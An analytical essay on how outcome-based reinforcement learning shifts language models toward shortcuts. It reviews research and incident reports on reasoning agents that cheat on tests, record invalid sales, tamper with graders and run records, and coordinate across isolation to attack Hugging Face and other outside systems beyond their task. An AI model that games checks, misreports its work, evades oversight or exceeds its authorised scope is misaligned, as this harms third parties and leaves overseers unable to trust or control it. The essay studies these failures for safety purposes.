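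Observers can also no longer read all of the agent's thinking. In the adapter, ARC Prize couldn't see the reasoning Astra carried from one action to the next. In the standard harness, Astra's notes were visible but full of shorthand it had invented, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening a particular mechanism. ARC Prize could still work out what this meant.

Models also don't always stay within written limits. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. A scaffold can include the same limit for both models, but training affects whether they follow it.

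## Training on outcomes: when the proposer itself changes

Best-of-$N$, tree search and agent loops can all return outputs the model would rarely suggest, but they don't change the model, so it starts the next task with the same probabilities. Developers of reasoning models also train the model on the results of its own search. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to write whatever led to a correct answer.

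### How the update works

One round of RLVR goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, commonly eight or sixteen.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, say 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program compares each attempt with the others at the same problem.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens of better-than-average attempts become likelier and those of worse ones less likely.
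5. The adjusted model moves on to the next batch of problems.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, makes the comparison in step 3 with

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets $A = 2.65$ and each failure gets $-0.38$. If seven succeed, each success gets only $0.38$. A rare success therefore changes the model much more than a common one. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

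Training on outcomes doesn't grade individual steps, so each token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. Many versions also clip the update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one update. But each update starts from the new probabilities, so the changes can compound. A limit of 10% per update would still permit an increase by a factor of almost 14,000 after 100 updates.

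### From rare to typical

In the earlier example, the proposer suggests an ordinary plan 99% of the time and a shortcut 0.1% of the time, and the shortcut works in 90% of attempts. A program that retries until something succeeds doesn't change those probabilities, however often it runs.

Now suppose that after each round, training makes the model propose each plan as often as that plan appeared among the successes, but doesn't make it better at carrying out either plan. The table gives the share of shortcuts among its proposals.

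| Rounds of training | Ordinary plan works 1 time in 2 | Ordinary plan works 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 27% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 99% | over 99.9% |

On the easier task, each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by only 1.8, but this compounds. An easy task therefore only delays shortcuts over repeated training, although it protected against them in a single search. In practice, training usually makes the ordinary plan work more often too, and the shortcut stops gaining once both work equally often.

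After training, a user who asks for a single answer gets the shortcut without a search, so no evaluator runs and there are no rejected candidates to inspect. Best-of-$N$ can still make an output at most $N$ times more likely, but the increase is now measured from the new proposer's probability for that output.

Training can also pick up tricks that the model rarely tries, because it draws on attempts at many problems. With 7,500 problems, eight attempts at each and 20 passes through the set, the model makes 1.2 million attempts. A trick it tries once in 100,000 attempts turns up about a dozen times, and if the checker rewards it, the model may learn to use it on other problems. Someone drawing eight samples for one problem would almost certainly not see it.

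### Can the base model already do it?

This account assumes that the model has to produce a success before training can reinforce it. So does RLVR teach a model anything new, or does it only make the model use what it had more reliably? Researchers have mostly tried to answer this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance is

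$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on the first attempt, in some cases by nearly 30%, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. The base models could also solve almost all the problems that their trained counterparts could.

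Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

Training can lower pass@k by concentrating success on fewer problems. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, while a trained model solves 60 of them 90% of the time and the rest never. Training has then raised pass@1 from 2% to 54% but lowered pass@256 from 99% to 60%.

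Yue and colleagues also measured the *perplexity* of the trained model's answers under the base model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives each token, so predictable text has low perplexity. On the two competition problems they examined, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own lower-perplexity answers. They conclude that training introduced no new reasoning paths.

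That is good evidence that most of the steps are familiar, but weaker evidence about the path as a whole. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so a few decisive ones hardly affect it. If one token in a 500-token answer has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by less than 3%. An answer can therefore have ordinary perplexity and still contain a step that the base model would almost never take.

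The experiments also compare training with search. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and a single draw from each trained model scored over 40 points below the base model's pass@256, its score when a perfect checker picks among 256 draws. Bangera and Gupta (2026) report in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* that Karan and Du matched the performance of RLVR without training or a checker, by using the base model's own probabilities to guide resampling from it. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, gave a different result in Yue and colleagues' comparison, where the distilled model stayed well above its base model at every $k$.

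### Gains hidden behind losses

A falling pass@k doesn't rule out new abilities, because it combines gains and losses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted the two separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 competition problems and tested it on three other problem sets. The base model failed 265 of the test problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of those at least once. After 20 passes, it solved only 38, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

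Some of the gains are probably luck. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, without having learned anything. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had just one correct answer, and only three had five or more. A second run of 256 attempts with the untrained model would have shown how many newly solved problems to expect by chance.

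Chen, Zheng and colleagues blame the losses on *overtraining*. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which makes pass@256 practically 100%. More training on that problem can't increase the number of problems solved at $k = 256$, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two of the test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

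They tested this explanation by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO would learn nothing from these, so they used an update that makes the failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two hard test sets, whereas training on problems the model often solved lowered it.

They then built a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. Its pass@256 was at least as high as the base model's on all four test sets, but on three the gain was 0.4 points or less. On the fourth, a competition with 30 problems, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems in a single training run. So the claim that the base model sets a ceiling on what RLVR can achieve looks too strong, though these experiments exceed the base model only slightly.

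### Better steps, longer plans

Larger gains appear when a task requires many steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) invented four systems of rules for combining symbols, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. In one, each letter stands for a number and the model adds two three-letter codes position by position, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five.

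Training raised the success rate to at least 12.5% on 22.6% of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. The average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%, far too high for luck to explain. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to how errors accumulate over a chain of steps. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem only 0.24% of the time, but at 70% per step it solves it 17% of the time. In the trained models, the product of the step accuracies correlated closely with success on whole problems. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps that they had previously mastered.

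Wang and colleagues call this a new capability. Yue and colleagues might reply that a model with a 0.24% chance of success would solve the problem 91% of the time in 1,000 attempts, so the base model could do it already. The disagreement is partly about how many attempts to allow. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Saying that a capability is "within" the base model therefore means little without stating the number of attempts.

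For longer plans, the difference is no longer a matter of definition. With 20 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from one in 29 billion attempts to one in about 1,250. Tree search also gets its advantage from improvements that compound at each step. Training builds the step-by-step selection into the proposer, which then needs no scorer when it runs. The trained model can then produce a plan that the base model would almost never complete, even though every step is familiar.

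Countdown is a puzzle like the Game of 24, but with a target that varies. Park, Kaur and Arora used it in 2025 to study how reinforcement learning combines skills. Wang and colleagues list that study among several that found a substantial rise in pass@k after training, contrary to Yue and colleagues. The choice of task may explain much of the disagreement. On ordinary mathematics, a base model has already seen many worked solutions and can solve most problems within a few hundred attempts, so training can add little at large $k$. In an artificial system, the model may be unreliable at every step, which leaves much more room for improvement.

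### Looking inside the network

Pass@k counts correct answers, so it can't show whether the model reached them in a new way. Bangera and Gupta looked for changes inside a 1-billion-parameter model, using 13 versions its developers had saved during RLVR. They inserted arithmetic errors into the model's own solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for one type of error, with no clear trend over training. Scores for the other two types were just as stable. A similar classifier could tell early versions from late ones with a score of 0.93 when it used activations at the final answer, but it did little better than chance at the intermediate steps.

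They conclude that RLVR makes the model more likely to produce its best reasoning first, without changing the reasoning itself. The evidence is thin for such a general claim. Pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain, and the earliest version had already been through 200 steps of RLVR. The classifiers also tested only whether the network registers an arithmetic slip, and a model could get much better at choosing a plan without any change in that ability. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas it fell in the larger models that Yue and colleagues tested.

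Venhoff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by intervening in the network. According to Bangera and Gupta's summary, Venhoff's team found directions in a base model's activations that correspond to kinds of reasoning. Adding one of these directions to the activations, a technique called steering, makes the base model reason in that way without changing its weights. The title of the team's 2025 paper, *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when*, gives their interpretation. But learning when to do something can matter a great deal. The restaurant owner's agent can already write a hygiene complaint, and training on rankings could teach it when to write one.

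### Byrnes's dilemma

If present models owe nearly everything to imitation, that may explain why they behave decently, and it may also limit how far they can go. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, builds an argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI) on this:

1. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work.
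2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.
3. Language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and the people they imitate aren't ruthless.
4. Imitation can't carry an AI far beyond human data, so superintelligence will have to come from consequentialism, in language models or in some other kind of AI.
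5. Consequentialist algorithms are ruthless by default, because they look for whatever maximises the objective. Nobody yet knows how to prevent this in a very capable system.

For step 3, Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues, Venhoff and colleagues, and Karan and Du. In an interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said more simply that when a situation resembles those in its training data, a language model does the useful thing a human usually did next. He also admitted that, if forced to guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated what these models can now do.

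The later experiments mostly support a limited version of step 3. Even where trained models solved new problems, they seem to have done so by performing familiar steps more reliably. But one commenter objected that developers now devote a growing share of training to reinforcement learning, so older papers may soon stop being relevant. Another asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if models stayed decent even once reinforcement learning dominated their training. Byrnes replied that pretraining could still have more influence even if reinforcement learning used a large share of the computing power. The experiments can't settle this, because they used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the runs by Wang and colleagues lasted only 100 updates.

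Byrnes said he would "maybe" be confused if trained models stayed decent while producing results that had a probability of around $10^{-100}$ under the base model, even with the cleverest sampling. The test needs the condition about sampling because small errors over many steps can also make a result this improbable. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 2,185-step task about once in $10^{100}$ attempts, while one with 99.9% accuracy completes it 11% of the time, without any new idea about what to do. Voting on each step could make the weaker model accurate enough to finish, so the condition excludes this case. A result that met the condition would have to involve steps that the base model hardly ever suggests.

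Step 4 rests on a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. Byrnes thinks present models couldn't develop new sciences there the way humanity did between 30,000 BC and today. To make lasting progress, they would have to keep updating their weights with their own discoveries, and they would need a way to select which ideas to keep. Errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. If they instead kept what worked, that test would act as an objective and, over the centuries, dilute what they had learned from people.

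AlphaEvolve fits part of this argument. It went beyond known mathematics by keeping whatever scored best, as Byrnes would expect. But the scaffold did the selecting, on a narrow problem, and the model's weights didn't change. Byrnes worries about systems that learn without limit from an objective in the wider world, and has no objection to ruthless optimisation in chess or chip design.

### Can an AI imitate human ambition?

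Several commenters questioned whether an AI must either imitate people or be ruthless, since humans invented science and agriculture by pursuing goals and most humans aren't sociopaths. One asked whether a model could learn by imitation whatever process people use to invent things, along with the social instincts that restrain them. Such a system would plan and learn from results but still care about people, as a good scientist does.

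Byrnes answered that imitation captures what people know at a given time, not how they learn. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people studying a branch of mathematics for a month would pick up the subject and the common misconceptions about it. He doubts that it would also pick up a general ability to make sense of new subjects that it could use to invent a field. The commenter pointed out that this describes a model that imitates people badly, since people do have that ability. Neither could settle the empirical question of whether better imitation would include it.

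Another commenter thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep a language model's character decent as it learns, if they kept training that character alongside everything else. Training on results then wouldn't have to become the only influence on the model. People also interpret new experiences in light of their values, which often reinforces those values. Byrnes suspects that many who hope for this haven't worked out what the updates would be, and that any source of truth strong enough to keep the learning on course would also gradually make the model less nice.

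Training on outcomes systematically weakens a scruple only where the scruple lowers the score. If honesty makes no difference to the reward, the updates may still weaken it by accident. If dishonest attempts succeed 90% of the time and honest ones 50%, each round favours dishonesty by a factor of 1.8, and character training has to favour honesty at least as strongly to offset this. One commenter expected such counterpressure because other AIs could judge whether behaviour was deceptive and penalise it. Byrnes replied that a capable system would learn what the judges look for and behave well when they might be watching. Experiments can test how trained agents act when a shortcut scores better.

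### A leash on training

Developers can also try to keep the model close to the original directly, by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two. In the example of the two plans, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty weight of 0.1, the shortcut would settle at about 5% of proposals on the easier task, however long training went on. With a weight of 0.001, it would make up almost all of them.

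Much of the research on RLVR omits this anchor. Chen, Zheng and colleagues set its weight to zero because earlier work had found that it can hurt performance when the reward is exact, and Wang and colleagues recorded the divergence but didn't penalise it. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their comparison of algorithms, then tested a weight of 0.001 separately. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty, so the anchor didn't preserve the variety of the base model's solutions. Most of these experiments had no penalty to keep the trained models close to their base models. The models more likely stayed close because training can only reinforce what a model already writes.

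Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that even a penalty that works as intended can fail to restrain a capable system. The penalty keeps the system close to a model that predicts trustworthy people, but that model can differ from the people themselves. In an unfamiliar situation, past examples don't settle what those people would do, so a good predictor has to spread its probability over many simple patterns of behaviour. Some of these are patterns that no trustworthy person would follow, but because the predictor gives them some probability, the penalty for following one is small.

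A simplified calculation shows how small. Suppose the predictor gives a weight $w$ to the possibility that the person it is predicting behaves according to some harmful policy $\pi$. Its probability $p$ for any course of action is then at least $w$ times the probability under $\pi$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) \le \log\frac{1}{w}.$$

If $w$ is one in a million, the divergence is at most 13.8 nats, however many steps the policy runs. Once the system has taken a few steps in character, the predictor assigns high probability to it continuing that way, so later steps add almost nothing to the penalty. If the penalty has a weight of 0.001, it subtracts at most 0.014 from the reward for the whole harmful policy, while a single success adds 1.

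Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that systems at the time were too weak to fail in exactly this way. A heavier penalty would discourage such a policy more strongly, but it would also discourage good ideas that are equally unlikely, as the penalty on unfamiliar answers does in best-of-$N$.

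## What reasoning agents do when a shortcut scores better

In early 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had language models play against a chess program. Some reasoning models tampered with the game although nobody had suggested it, while older chat models did so only after the researchers nudged them.

We would expect this if training on outcomes makes models less likely to avoid illegitimate shortcuts. But reasoning models differ from older chat models in several ways. They are trained on outcomes, write long chains of thought, and are newer and more capable. Any of these differences could explain the tampering. To find the cause, a researcher has to vary the prompt, the scaffold, the amount of reasoning or the training, and keep the rest fixed.

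### One model, different instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to report that 7 isn't prime. The researchers told the models to follow the description, so any model that passed all the tests had broken its instructions. The benchmark used 103 short, self-contained problems and 349 tasks that involve fixing bugs in real software.

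The models cheated much more on the real software tasks than on the short problems. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software tasks and 2.9% of the short problems. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the prompt or the loop but not the model. In these tasks, the altered tests also contradict one another.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
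| Loose prompt → strictest prompt | GPT-5 | Short problems | 92% → 1% |
| Loose prompt → strictest prompt | o3 | Short problems | over 85% → 33% |
| Looser prompt → strict prompt | GPT-5 | Real software | 66% → 54% |
| Looser prompt → strict prompt | Claude Opus 4.1 | Real software | 55% → 50% |
| Option to flag the task for a human | GPT-5 | Real software | 54% → 9% |
| Option to flag the task for a human | o3 | Real software | 49% → 12% |
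| One submission → several | Average of all models | Real software | 33% → 38% |

All the prompts forbade editing the tests. The strictest one also told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. On the original, solvable problems, the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to the scores.

Retries had little effect on cheating. If each submission independently had a 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would produce at least one cheat 98% of the time. The actual rate was 38%, so a model that doesn't cheat on a task at first usually doesn't start after a few failures. This comparison may understate the effect of feedback, because an agent working on real software can run the tests itself before submitting.

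More elaborate scaffolds, which gave the models extra tools, raised the cheating rate on real software and, for most models, on the short problems too, with o3 as the main exception. Zhong and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the models mostly in scaffolds with tools, which would make them more inclined to cheat there. If so, training can affect the results of a scaffold experiment even when the weights are fixed, because the scaffold brings out habits the model already has.

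Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, because a model can hardly exploit tests it can't see. It also lowered performance on the original tasks.

The models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, which seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which harder tasks led to more shortcuts. But the ordinary plan never works on an impossible task, however easy the original was, so difficulty can only affect the shortcut. On a hard task, the agent has to understand a lot of code before it can cheat. The calculation assumed that a shortcut works equally well at every difficulty, which is evidently not always true in real software.

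### More reasoning

Zhong and colleagues kept reasoning effort at medium. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) varied it and tested models in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent can protect its ratings by not sending angry customers the rating link. In a third, the model must summarize several articles, one of which is missing, and the checker accepts any text in the right format.

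All six models tested at both low and high effort took more shortcuts overall at high effort. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, all six would change in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The effect was small, though, and the error bars overlap for three of the models. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the shortcuts. In the sales setting, more reasoning made Claude models record fewer invalid sales but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro record more.

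The two Claude models also took shortcuts at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. Reasoning can give a model time to find a loophole or to decide against using it, and the outcome seems to depend on the model and the situation. The link between reasoning and shortcuts is much weaker here than the chess study suggested, which points to training as the more important difference between reasoning models and chat models.

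### Before and after training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained model took shortcuts more often than the original, with increases ranging from 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in settings without code and by 301% in settings with code. Since the developers had trained these models largely on mathematics and programming, the larger rise in settings with code suggests that the training is responsible.

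These pairs come closest to isolating the effect of outcome training, but in three of them the first model wasn't a reasoning model, so training also made it reason at length before acting. Some of the untrained models also couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

In the fourth pair, from the OLMo family, both models wrote out their reasoning. That pair had the smallest increase, 32%, which might mean longer reasoning accounts for part of the change in the others. But the first OLMo model had learned from the written reasoning of two models already trained by reinforcement learning, so it could have picked up their habits. Its successor had also been through a second kind of training, on preferences between answers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the developers had accidentally rewarded cheating, or whether the reasoning style such training produces leads to shortcuts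 by itself.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Shortcuts can make it impossible to measure a model's ability. METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same basic scaffold.

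| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. When it left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks, because every attempt it had at them involved cheating. We would expect this pattern from agents that retry until something succeeds, since shortcuts take over once the ordinary plan rarely works.

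Sol and the earlier models used the same scaffold, so we can learn something about Sol itself by comparing them. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from Sol's training, its longer reasoning or its greater ability. METR also notes that the prompt and task wording affect how often models cheat.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the exercises were impossible, which their designers hadn't realised. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

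For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the incident. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

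The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the secret strings without doing the exercises. But they believed that a grader would read the record of each run and reject a string obtained the wrong way. So they set out to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it, hoping that data held at Hugging Face would help. METR concluded that this was their main motive, rather than stealing correct solutions. Many of the agents were already confident that their exercise had no solution.

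The agents attacked another company because of a check they had inferred from a research paper. OpenAI had never turned that check on, so the strings would have passed.

The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway, because they expected the results to be useful to the whole group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercise but would give the others information. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed an interest in altering the records of their own runs, and about 7% did so in small tests. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated grader rather than a human reader.

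The incident had no control group, so we can't tell what caused the behaviour. It involved Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI called highly persistent, along with impossible exercises, an accidental means of communication and very many attempts. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

It does show how a rare proposal can spread. A single agent set up the main message board. If one agent in 10,000 would do that, a developer who tests a hundred agents will probably never see it. But once the board existed, its contents became part of the other agents' input and changed what they were likely to do next. Of the 533 agents that had been using it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

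### Two models, opposite rankings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software the target relies on.

In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra behaved better than Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. In one simulation, Astra's behaviour raised 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol, though Astra searched for login credentials more often.

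Both rankings can be right, because a model's tendency to exceed its limits depends on the situation, as GPT-5's rates of 1% and 54% in *ImpossibleBench* suggest. OpenAI may have trained Astra to behave well in situations like those in its own tests, and this may have carried over only partly to AISI's tests. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

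METR had found Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was so overt, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A good result on one developer's test is therefore ambiguous until somebody tests the model elsewhere. Comparing Astra with Sol can't identify a cause either, since the models may differ in training, ability and style of reasoning.

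### Agents that stop, and agents that tell

Some agents decline the shortcut. One agent that found the message board refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because it was malicious. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated far less once it could flag a faulty task for a human, although flagging ended the run without a pass.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that in hacking exercises with set rules, some models considered a forbidden action in their reasoning and decided against it, while others considered whether it would be cheating and went ahead. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs, but more capable models didn't consistently cheat more often. AISI infers that the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, affect how often models cheat. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model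 tried so persistently to reach the institute's own systems that it set off a security alert.

Asking a model afterwards what it did is not a reliable check. The models didn't always admit to taking the forbidden action, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either, because it often didn't discuss the action.

Serious violations still occur in only a minority of runs. In August, AISI reviewed 122 runs of another hacking exercise and found agents acting out of bounds in 10 of them. Nine of those appear to be among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one among Sol's 35. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but the agents also had live internet access.

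The prompt makes some incidents harder to interpret. Anthropic, which develops Claude, investigated four cases in which its models attacked real systems during an evaluation. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. An agent that attacks what it has been told is a simulated company may just be doing the exercise. That explanation doesn't fit the Hugging Face agents, which described the attack as out of scope in their own reasoning.

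### Maximizers or corner-cutters?

Some people would read all this as a sign that the models learned a human manner from text, learned to maximize the score from training on outcomes, and drop the manner when it conflicts with the score. The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence for this view, because the agents spent days searching for ways to fool their grader, which is the behavior Turner warned about. The increase in shortcuts after reinforcement learning also fits.

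But a model trying only to pass tests would ignore an instruction that prevented it from passing. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5 gave up the pass on 99% of the short problems. These experiments can't test whether it was instead maximising its developers' approval, with the prompt indicating what they would approve of, because that explanation would fit almost any result. It is also hard to explain the agents that risked their own exercises to help the group as maximisers of their own scores.

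The other reading is that the proposer still suggests what a person might suggest, but the restraint that would stop most people has weakened. Most of the shortcuts are familiar from human behavior. Salespeople record doubtful sales on the last day of the quarter, and programmers edit a test that won't pass. The excuses are familiar too. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified code that contradicted its task by citing compatibility with older versions, and the model monitoring it for cheating accepted this.

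The comparison of models before and after training supports this. The largest increase in any pair was 170%, so the untrained models already took the same shortcuts more than a third as often. Best-of-3 could produce that 2.7-fold increase without any training, and best-of-4 could reach even the fourfold average increase in the programming settings. This kind of training made existing habits more common. However, the researchers deliberately chose shortcuts that require little skill, so models had few chances to come up with a strange one.

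I would therefore expect the second reading to hold for most of the cheating that researchers have measured so far.

This is less comforting than it sounds, because the case for heuristics depended mostly on agents picking up human restraint, and that restraint has weakened. The agents still take the kinds of steps a person would, but they don't keep to the norms a person would follow.

The Hugging Face attack as a whole was also unlike human behaviour. Asking for help, sharing notes and dividing up work are ordinary steps, but people don't assemble a group of 700 and break into a company to find out how an exercise is marked. Weaker restraint on ordinary steps was enough to produce the attack, given thousands of agents and a place to leave messages.

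The two readings lead to different predictions about shortcuts that hardly anyone would think of. If training mainly weakens restraint, the untrained model should assign a fairly high probability to each step of a trained model's shortcut, given the same preceding text. If training creates maximizers, the untrained model should almost never generate some of the decisive steps. Anyone with one of the open pairs could calculate those probabilities, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report only how often the models cheated.
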